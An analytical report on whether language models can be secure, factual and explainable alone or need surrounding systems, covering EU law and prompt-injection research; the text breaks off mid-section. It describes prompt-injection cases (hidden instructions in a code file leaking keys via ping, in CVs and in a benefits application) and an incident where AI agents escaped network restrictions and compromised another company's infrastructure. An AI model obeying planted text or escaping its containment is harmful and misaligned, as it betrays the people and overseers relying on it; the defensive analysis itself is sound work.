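# Security, factuality and explainability in large language models: what the model can deliver alone and what needs a surrounding system

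## Three properties, and the difference between a model and a system

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies and public offices build these models into products that answer questions, write software, summarise files and draft decisions. Customers, courts and regulators expect whoever deploys these products to keep them secure against attackers, ensure that what they state is true, and explain what they did.

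Researchers dispute whether an LLM can meet these demands. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) argues that LLMs cannot satisfy good security practice or the duties of EU law. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that securing large models substantially reduces their accuracy. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argues that LLMs produce plausible but not necessarily correct output, so a trustworthy AI has to combine them with formal reasoning.

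Other authors start from what can surround the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) surround the model with symbolic components, software that derives conclusions from explicit rules or logic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also addresses two opposing positions. It describes work on making the model itself robust as the dominant approach in the field, and it replies to critics who expect a sufficiently capable model to break out of any system.

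### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training has set, usually billions of them. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is therefore a product of single steps:

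$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The decoding procedure either always picks the most probable token or samples, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15. If the procedure samples from these probabilities without adjusting them, the model will name Sydney in about three runs out of twenty, through the same process that produces the right answer in most runs.

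Nearly all current LLMs use an architecture called the Transformer, whose central operation is attention. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set it out as follows. The network represents each token as a row of numbers in a matrix X. It multiplies X by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

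Here d_q is the length of a query. The products of queries and keys measure how relevant each token is to each other token, and softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. Each token's new row is the weighted sum of the value rows. In models that generate text, this sum includes only the token itself and earlier tokens. The network repeats this through many layers, with other learned operations in between.

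The developer's instructions, the user's question and a web page all enter this calculation as rows of the same matrix. Developers can separate them with markers, but those markers are also tokens.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens the network can take in at once. Information that is neither in the window nor encoded in the weights cannot affect the output, so a payslip or this morning's news has an effect only if someone puts it in the window.

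A language model is first trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning, often with human feedback, then turns it into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Both stages change the model's weights, and neither adds a list of facts or rules that the model could later look up.

### The line between model and system

In this report, a *bare model* is the trained network and its decoding procedure. It takes in text and produces text, and nothing outside it adds to, checks or restricts either. The *surrounding system* is everything else in a deployed product, such as document retrieval, tools, checkers, access limits, logs and human review. A *hybrid system* combines a bare model with components that use explicit rules, stored documents or formal checks.

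People disagree about where a model ends and a system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which define the model only by its relation to a system. They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, which described a model in 2022 as a representation of the system's environment and in 2024 as a core component that makes inferences.

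They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system adds at least an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk accordingly says that an AI agent, a product in which a model acts through tools, is typically a system because it usually has some form of interface. The term *bare model* also explicitly includes the decoding procedure, because without one the model produces only probabilities and no statement that could be true or false.

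The distinction between a model and a system can determine who is to blame for an output. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the system's components had elicited the output.

A component belongs to the bare model if it still works when someone copies the weights to their own computer and runs them with only a decoding loop. Ludvigsen similarly observes that people who run a model on their own hardware do not get the support systems that a vendor's app adds. Most components are easy to place with this test, but a few need more thought.

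A system prompt is text that the product's developer puts ahead of the user's messages, such as an instruction to answer only questions about housing. It is not in the weights and is removed in the test, so it belongs to the surrounding system. Sun and colleagues classify it the same way. But nothing outside the network enforces it. Whether the model complies depends on how training has shaped its response to such text, so a developer who uses a system prompt as a safeguard is still relying on the bare model.

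Many models now generate reasoning text, sometimes pages of it, before they answer. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer by the same loop, so the reasoning is part of the bare model, even if it resembles a separate check. If another program scans the reasoning and can stop the answer, that program is part of the surrounding system.

A refusal can come from the model or from the system around it. Fine-tuning can make a refusal the likely continuation of a dangerous request, so that the model refuses without help from any other component. A system can also include a separate filter that withholds the model's finished answer. The user may see the same apology in both cases, so testing the product does not by itself show whether the model or the filter produced the refusal.

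A second copy of the model used as a checker is part of the surrounding system, even though its weights are identical to those of the first. It runs separately, on input that the developer's software selects, and its verdict determines whether the answer is sent. It is therefore a verifier, a component that accepts or rejects an output by a stated test. A model that reviews its own answer within one run, with no program acting on the result, is still a bare model. Running the checker separately does not make it independent of the model it checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that an LLM in this role remains vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and it cites attacks that get past a model and its guard together.

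In a built-in web search, the network generates tokens that encode a request. Ordinary software recognises the request, queries a search engine and pastes the results into the context window, and the network continues from there. The decision to search and the search terms come from the bare model and the results come from the surrounding system, although vendors tend to present the whole feature as something the model can do.

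### Security, factuality, explainability

**Security** is how well a product stops attackers from making it do or disclose things its owner has not permitted. Ludvigsen separates it from safety, which concerns failures that no adversary causes, such as those from accidents or design flaws. The attack most specific to LLM products is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read and the model follows them.

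Much of the news about AI and security is about using AI to break into other people's computers. A model's skill at hacking is separate from how well the product built around it is protected. In one incident, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents got around their network restrictions and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in demonstrated the models' hacking ability, while the bypassed restrictions were a failure to protect OpenAI's own product. No outside attacker directed the agents, so by Ludvigsen's definition this second failure would count as a safety failure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses a broader definition of security and aims to prevent any prohibited action, whatever its cause. This report uses *security* in the narrower sense, though a mechanism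 that blocks a forbidden action will usually block it whether or not an attacker is behind it.

**Factuality** means that a statement agrees with the facts. Groundedness means that an answer agrees with the documents supplied to the model, even if those documents are wrong. If a leaflet misprints a dose and the model repeats it, the answer is grounded but false. If the model uses what it learned in training to correct the dose without saying so, the answer is factual but ungrounded, and a pharmacist who wanted a summary of the leaflet gets an inaccurate one.

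The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure. Atakishiyev and colleagues apply it to convincing but factually incorrect content, and in the same passage they worry about statements that seem correct but have no grounding in evidence. Lenat and Marcus retell a case of the factual kind. A physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, and it cited a nonexistent article with an invented title, in a real journal, by people who had published there.

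**Explainability** is the ability to give a person a true and usable account of why an output or decision came about. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. Lenat and Marcus describe a demanding version, in which a user can keep asking "Why is that?" until the answers end in first principles or given facts, each with a known source. They concede that people seldom hold one another to this standard, but they expect it in science and in important decisions about health or money.

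According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, researchers sometimes treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms. When they distinguish the two, interpretability traditionally means that a person can understand a model's workings directly, as with a small decision tree, and explainability means using secondary methods on models too complex for that. In this report, *interpretability* of LLMs means the study of the network's internals. Such a study may correctly identify which parts of a network were active without giving a rejected applicant a reason they could contest. Transparency means disclosing who made the product, what data went into it and how it performed in tests. A vendor can publish all of this and still be unable to explain a particular output.

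Checking a decision also differs from checking its explanation, because a correct decision can be given a wrong explanation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* starts from the premise that existing hybrid systems can test whether a decision follows from the rules, but that none was designed to test whether the explanation an agency sends to the person affected is legally adequate.

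### What "cannot be jointly achieved" can mean

A sceptic who claims that an LLM cannot achieve the three properties jointly may mean that at least one of them is out of reach even by itself. The argument is then about that one property, and the word "jointly" adds nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a claim of this type about security only. It conjectures, but does not claim to prove, that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside the model that are meant to keep instructions apart from data.

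The sceptic may instead mean a trade-off, where improving one property makes another worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for a trade-off between accuracy and security in training. They use "security" to mean privacy of the training data and resistance to poisoned data, and "accuracy" to mean how well the model fits the data, so their argument does not directly apply to factuality and prompt injection. A single method that improved one property without worsening the others would count against a trade-off claim, but not against the claim that some property is unattainable.

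The complaint may instead be that all three properties hold together too rarely, even though each holds often. Suppose each holds in 95 percent of cases. If the failures are independent, all three hold in 0.95³, or about 86 percent. Without that assumption, the joint figure lies between 85 percent, if the failures never coincide, and 95 percent, if they always do. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a year would then have between 500 and 1,500 with at least one failure. Narrowing that range requires testing all three properties on the same cases, because separate tests don't show how the failures overlap.

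Rates of this kind suit factuality better than security, because an attacker keeps trying rather than sending in a random sample of documents. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The acceptable failure rate also depends on what the product is for, and cannot be settled by calculation.

### "The model is not enough" and "a system is enough"

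Many arguments for surrounding systems begin by showing that the model alone falls short, but this does not prove that a given addition will make up the shortfall. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had a surrounding system that required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how a malicious prompt hidden in a code file could make the assistant read secret keys and send them to an attacker inside the address lookup that `ping` triggers.

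The paper limits its guarantees to cases where the written policy captures what the users and the organisation intend, the enforcing software works correctly, and every relevant action passes through that software. It describes matching policy to intention as an open research problem. It also leaves hallucination outside its scope, so even if its programme succeeded completely, it would secure only one of the three properties.

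Proposals that address the content of answers also have limits. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can guarantee error-free output from the model. It aims to add guarantees about the constraints that developers impose on the interaction and the outcome of the scripts that run it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* holds that retrieval and step-by-step prompting cannot give the guarantees that high-stakes uses need, but also finds that validated end-to-end alternatives are scarce. Its own design applies deterministic checks to structured claims but relies on a semantic similarity score for free text, which is a much weaker test.

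One broken system also does not show that systems in general cannot work. In the OpenAI incident, the agents escaped through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make internet requests on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to incomplete enforcement and denies that it proves containment ineffective. That reasoning seems fair, but those who believe in complete enforcement still have to build a system that achieves it.

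### The benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office uses an assistant built on an LLM. The assistant reads an applicant's documents, applies the income limit and drafts a decision for a clerk. The limit is 1,400 euros a month plus 400 euros for each child.

An applicant has one child, so her limit is 1,800 euros. She earns 1,750 euros a month and therefore qualifies. One of the uploaded documents contains a hidden instruction.

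## What the law requires of models and of systems

Three EU laws set most of the legal requirements for security, factuality and explainability. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI products according to their risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. None of these laws requires perfection, and they place most duties on those who supply or use a system and few on those who train a model.

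### Duties on systems and duties on models

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or decisions. LLMs are the standard example of a general-purpose AI model, which the same article defines as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many products.

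A *provider* develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who supply the EU market, wherever they are based.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and systems used as safety components in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Under Article 15, their providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 13, they must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and supply instructions that state its measured accuracy.

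Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision a separate right to demand an explanation from the deployer. The right applies if the deployer relied on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

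Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties. Article 53 requires them to document the model and tell the companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found no matching duty to make these models robust against accidental faults.

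Neither article requires a model's statements to be true or its outputs to be explainable. The law therefore sets almost no standard for a bare model's factuality or explainability until someone turns it into a high-risk system. The provider of that system then needs the model supplier's help. Under the amended Article 25, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider will get, and authorities can fine those who breach this duty.

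### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Papers written before mid-2026 often give the original date.

| Provision | Who must comply | What they must do | Applies from |
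|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Make output interpretable for deployers; reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of an Annex III system | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, formally |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; with systemic risk, also test and protect it | 2 August 2025 |
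| GDPR, Articles 5 and 15 | Organisation that controls the data | Take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate; explain automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| CRA, Annex I | Manufacturer of a digital product | Ensure appropriate cybersecurity; handle vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |

Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply come under them only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The law firm COBALT notes that the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of older generative systems have until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content.

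It is less clear when people can use the right in Article 86. The Omnibus did not change the article's date, but the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk applies only from December 2027. The most natural reading is that few people can use the right before then, though a court could decide that Article 86 applies independently of the classification article.

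The legislators said the delay was partly because technical standards were late. A harmonised standard is a detailed specification that the Commission has accepted, and a provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. In July 2026 the European Union still described them as delayed. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so providers may have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

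### Why "appropriate" does not mean zero error

Nolte and colleagues interpret "appropriate" using Articles 8 and 9. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires providers to balance the measures that serve different requirements, and allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. On cybersecurity, they add that nobody can foresee every attack and that attackers adapt to each defence. One successful attack therefore does not prove a breach of Article 15. Compliance depends on whether the provider's defences matched the state of the art and whether the remaining risk was acceptable for the system's intended purpose.

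They also notice that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attackers. They infer a slightly lower duty against attackers, whom providers cannot control. The difference in wording seems too small to support this inference, since the opening paragraph of Article 15 applies the same word, "appropriate", to both.

Nolte and colleagues find several gaps in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The Act does not define accuracy, so the provider chooses how to measure it, and that choice can hide failures. For example, an assistant that gets 98 percent of 10,000 applications right makes 200 errors. If 150 of them concern the 1,000 applicants who sent handwritten payslips, accuracy for that group is only 85 percent. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Act's rules on technical documentation require accuracy figures for specific groups as well as for the overall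 purpose. Because accuracy depends on the intended purpose, the relevant measure for an assistant that summarises documents may be groundedness instead of factuality.

The Act also requires "consistent" performance over the system's lifecycle but does not specify how much variation it allows. This matters for any LLM that samples its answers, because the same prompt can produce different outputs.

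Another gap is that most technical research tests models, while Article 15 applies to systems. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. That could miss some of the most serious failures in LLM products. A model that occasionally follows planted instructions and a mail tool that sends whatever it receives might each pass a separate test but leak a confidential file when used together. The paper does recommend that evaluators describe how components depend on one another.

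Article 15 also requires measures against "AI-specific vulnerabilities" but does not define them. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining the same system with its AI model replaced by fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it is AI-specific. Prompt injection clearly meets this test.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and sets no required level for any property. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, among them validity and reliability, security and resilience, and explainability and interpretability. NIST expects trade-offs between them, for example between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and accepts that not every characteristic matters in every setting. It leaves these trade-offs to the organisation, but warns that an accurate system can still be undesirable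 if nobody can understand it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider may balance the measures for different requirements but may not drop a requirement.

### Accuracy and explanation in data protection law

The GDPR applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The rule covers only information about identifiable people, so a chatbot that names the wrong capital of Australia does not breach it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a case that does raise the issue, in which a Norwegian user asked ChatGPT about himself and it invented a story that he had murdered his children.

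Li and colleagues doubt that the GDPR's right to rectification suits such cases. It depends on someone being able to find the faulty record and correct it, but a language model generates its statement anew each time. The right works much better in a system that keeps personal facts in a database and makes the model use them.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every computational step would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims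 that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

For LLMs, the words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, and a plausible reason that the model writes afterwards may not be one. But the Court did not ask for an account of a network's internals. An organisation can satisfy the ruling if the surrounding system applies a known rule to known data and can show that it did.

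This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may still apply when a human signs the decision. In its December 2023 ruling in case C-634/21, the Court treated an automated credit score as itself a decision where the lender drew strongly on it.

### Harms that accuracy rules miss

Li and colleagues also argue more broadly that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy and overlook answers that mislead without being false, for example by flattering the user or presenting a commercial recommendation as neutral advice. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which users trust a more accurate model more and therefore check it less. They also object that the code of practice for general-purpose models leaves hallucination off its list of systemic risks.

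The paper is right that Article 15 does not apply to a general chatbot that gives people everyday advice, and that a true but selective answer can do harm. But it overstates the gap in places. It says that Article 15 covers only Annex III systems, although it also covers Annex I products, and it lists CV evaluation as a use outside the high-risk rules, although Annex III includes recruitment.

The evidence for the paradox is indirect. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with 54 participants in which people who wrote with an LLM showed lower brain connectivity and less attachment to their work, and another with 293 authors in which AI help made stories more alike. Both studies compare people who used AI with people who did not. To show that greater accuracy causes the harm, a study would have to compare more accurate models with less accurate ones. The criticism gives good reason to regulate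 other properties as well as accuracy, but not to lower the standard for accuracy.

### Do language models breach security law?

Ludvigsen argues that companies breach both professional norms and EU law when they use LLMs to build and run security infrastructure without other systems around them. He reasons that good security requires components that people understand and that work precisely, and that LLMs meet neither requirement. He concludes that companies should not use LLMs where they cannot surround them with other systems. The same reasoning would extend to products other than security infrastructure.

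He begins with five norms. Engineers should not rely on secrecy for the core of a system, should follow best practice, should ideally follow the state of the art, should understand every component and its weaknesses, and should keep the system available. He calls these norms idealistic and says they do not always apply together.

Annex I of the CRA requires manufacturers to ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Where applicable, and based on a risk assessment, they must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorised access and limit the ways an attacker could get in. They must also list the software components and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Annex I sets no error rate and does not require anyone to understand the inner workings of every component. It is therefore less demanding than Ludvigsen's reading, which takes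 all these requirements to demand precision.

He also calls the AI Act's "appropriate" standard weaker than those of the CRA and of NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important organisations. Yet both of those laws also require security appropriate to the risk. Organisations must consider the state of the art and the cost under NIS2, and the AI Act also refers to the state of the art. The EU has since linked the laws more closely, so a high-risk system that meets the CRA's conditions now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. One condition is that the manufacturer demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so this route does not lower the standard.

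His next premise is that LLMs are neither understood nor precise. Nobody can fully explain how a large model produces a given answer, and models do make errors, but some of his support is weak. He claims that LLMs violate Kerckhoffs's principle unless a company builds them in-house and fully understands them. That principle requires a system to stay secure even when attackers know its design. Publishing a model's weights leaves little about it secret, yet the model is still hard to understand. On precision, he says that errors above a couple of percent are unacceptable and that even a rate near 99 percent, presumably of correct answers, falls short, but he offers no measurement for either figure. His evidence that LLMs write poor code comes mainly from 2022 and 2023 studies of GitHub Copilot, which are weak evidence about current models.

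The step from these premises to a breach of the law is the weakest part of the argument. EU law regulates products and organisations and does not prohibit opaque components, and Ludvigsen acknowledges that Article 15 requires measures against AI-specific attacks only "where appropriate". His strongest argument rests on the CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is well known, and if no training can fully remove it, a product that lets planted text trigger a harmful action may be unlawful. But the CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness of the product, so if software outside the model reliably blocks the action, the manufacturer can argue that the weakness is no longer exploitable.

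That supports his conclusion that LLMs need secondary systems around them. He says little about which systems would be enough, and he suspects that a small model under heavy supervision might cost more than doing without one.

Ludvigsen regards symbolic AI as predictable and thinks it would avoid most of the weaknesses of LLMs. He concedes that both kinds of AI have trouble with traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did. He does not develop the point, but Article 12 of the AI Act supports it. The article requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, whatever technology they use, so a high-risk rule engine that keeps no logs would also fail to comply.

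A system that uses rules instead of an LLM can still fall under the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues treat systems that only follow human-written rules as non-AI, and recital 12 of the Act supports this reading. But the list of AI technologies that the European Union added in 2026 includes symbolic AI and expert systems. The Act's definition probably covers software that draws its own inferences from encoded knowledge, but not simple fixed rules.

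### The law in the benefits office

The benefits office is a deployer, and the company that sold it the assistant is the provider. If the office built the assistant on a general-purpose model, it is also the provider. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the assistant is almost certainly high-risk. The provider must therefore make it accurate enough for this task. If the assistant overlooks the applicant's child, it will apply a limit of 1,400 euros and wrongly propose a refusal. The hidden instruction exploits an AI-specific vulnerability under the test of Nolte and colleagues, because a program that only compares 1,750 with 1,800 would not follow it. Article 15 therefore calls for measures against it. If the office refused her, Article 86 would entitle her to know what the assistant contributed and which income, number of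 children and limit the office used, but not how the network's weights produced the draft. If clerks routinely approve the drafts without checking them, she could probably also demand an explanation under the GDPR. An assistant that goes into use before 2 December 2027 and does not change significantly need not meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements until 2 August 2030, but the GDPR applies from the first day of use.

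## Security within the model: instructions and data in one text

The hidden instruction in the applicant's file can do harm only if the model follows it. A model on its own has no separate component that determines which sentences are instructions, so the same weights process the applicant's payslip and determine whether the model follows a command written underneath it.

### How a sentence in a document becomes a command

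Before the model runs, ordinary software joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the uploaded documents into one text. Role tags between the pieces label each one as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model. Web pages and files that an assistant opens usually get the tool tag.

The network then looks up each token's embedding, a row of numbers, in a single table, and these rows make up the matrix X. The word "approve" gets the same row in the clerk's request as in the applicant's letter. Fine-tuning has made the model likely to carry out a request in the text, and less likely to do so if the request is under a tool tag. Both are learned tendencies of the same weights. If a planted sentence resembles a genuine request closely enough, the model can obey it despite the tag.

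Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tag matters. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the tag around a token from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning under the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the researchers put the whole conversation under user tags. Across four open models and 200 real conversations, text in the style of a user scored 76 to 88 percent as user text even under a tool tag.

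In these models, writing style leaves almost the same trace as a tag and outweighs the tag when the two conflict. The trace also predicts behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command constant and varied the wording around it. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of attempts where the command scored lowest as user text and in 70 percent where it scored highest. They conclude that models resist familiar attacks because they have memorised them, and that models do not reliably register where a text came from. The evidence is good for the open models they probed, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters, but they did not probe larger ones.

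### The comparison with databases

Older software had a similar problem. A web shop might look up a customer by pasting the name from a form into a command in SQL, the language of most databases. If someone typed SQL instead of a name, the database would execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and passes the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without the name, so nothing put into the slot can become an instruction.

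A language model has no such slot. Unlike a database, which can store a letter without interpreting it, the benefits assistant has to work out what the letter means, including legitimate requests such as "please use my new address". Even a perfect label marking the letter as data would not settle which of those requests the office wants the assistant to act on.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query will choose the wrong protections. In his view, training a model to favour instructions over data, or highlighting the data, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

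David C proposes to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged outsider tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but he thinks nobody can fully fix it in a language model. Its owner therefore has to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should perhaps not use an LLM at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. He recommends rule-based safeguards on what the system can do, and quotes a rule of thumb from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

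He writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection. He argues this from how models work but does not prove it.

His example is a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports a study of about 200,000 real CVs from a commercial screening company. Around 1 percent contained hidden injections, a share that had risen over the preceding one to two years. The study also found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than planted instructions. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not help against invented qualifications, because they are false data.

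### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. Their preprint considers a model that receives a trusted text s followed by an untrusted text u. It looks only at the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. The security property it defines, *semantic-faithful control*, requires that two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same control decisions:

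$$u\equiv u'\;\Rightarrow\;C(s,u)=C(s,u')$$

Here C gives the probability of each control decision. The model may refuse a dangerous request and accept a harmless one, but changing only the encoding of a request must not turn a refusal into an acceptance.

The proof combines three results. One concerns provenance, which means whether a piece of text came from the trusted or the untrusted side. Suppose someone has to guess this from the network's internal representation Z, and both sides are equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

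$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac12\left(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}},P_{\text{untrusted}})\right)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible guesser is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the error reaches zero only at a distance of 1.

Another result concerns exposure. At any position c where the network computes a control decision, the attention sum splits into a trusted part T and an untrusted part U:

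$$\tilde h_c=\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}W_Vh_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}W_Vh_j$$

The weights α measure how much each token contributes, and W_V is the matrix that produces the value rows. If the untrusted sum were always zero, the model could not use the applicant's documents. So in any useful model, untrusted text enters the calculation that decides whether to call a tool.

People can express the same content in a practically unlimited number of ways, and training covers only a finite number of them. A model that behaves correctly on the training examples may still behave incorrectly on the rest.

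From these results, Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared network can guarantee semantic-faithful control. The theorem assumes that trusted and untrusted text pass through the same network, that nothing in the architecture permanently enforces the distinction between them, and that the network itself makes the control decisions. It does not apply to models that process the two kinds of text in separate encoders, models whose attention structure prevents untrusted text from influencing control decisions, or systems in which outside software decides which tools may run.

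The argument has weak points. The overlap is obvious for raw embeddings, because instructions and documents use the same words, but the paper assumes it for the later layers, where the network has taken the context into account. It supports this assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but it measures a different kind of distance there, and a moderate value does not show that the distributions overlap. The last step of the proof also concludes that the model makes the wrong decision on an unseen text because training does not guarantee the right one, but the model may well decide correctly without that guarantee.

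Semantic-faithful control also differs somewhat from resistance to prompt injection. The paper mainly treats texts as equivalent if they differ only in encoding. On that reading, a model that obeyed every planted command, in any encoding, would satisfy the property. A broader reading, which treats a planted command as adding nothing relevant to the task, would be closer to what a security engineer wants.

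The defensible part of the paper's argument is that training on examples cannot by itself certify a model against all injections. This does not establish how often injections would succeed. An attacker could in principle guess an encryption key on the first try, but banks rely on encryption because they can calculate that the probability is negligible. Nobody can calculate the probability that an inventive attacker will succeed against a language model, so the case against relying on the model has to come from measurement. In the paper's small test, two open models refused the harmful request in all five attacks, though the wording and length of their answers changed.

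### Defences in the training and in the embeddings

Developers have tried to create the missing boundary inside the model, most commonly through an *instruction hierarchy*. Fine-tuning teaches the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to use text from tools only as information. This ranking depends on the tags, so the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured affects it directly. They also found that the model identifies text as the developer's most strongly at the start of the prompt and less strongly further in, which may explain why long system prompts lose priority.

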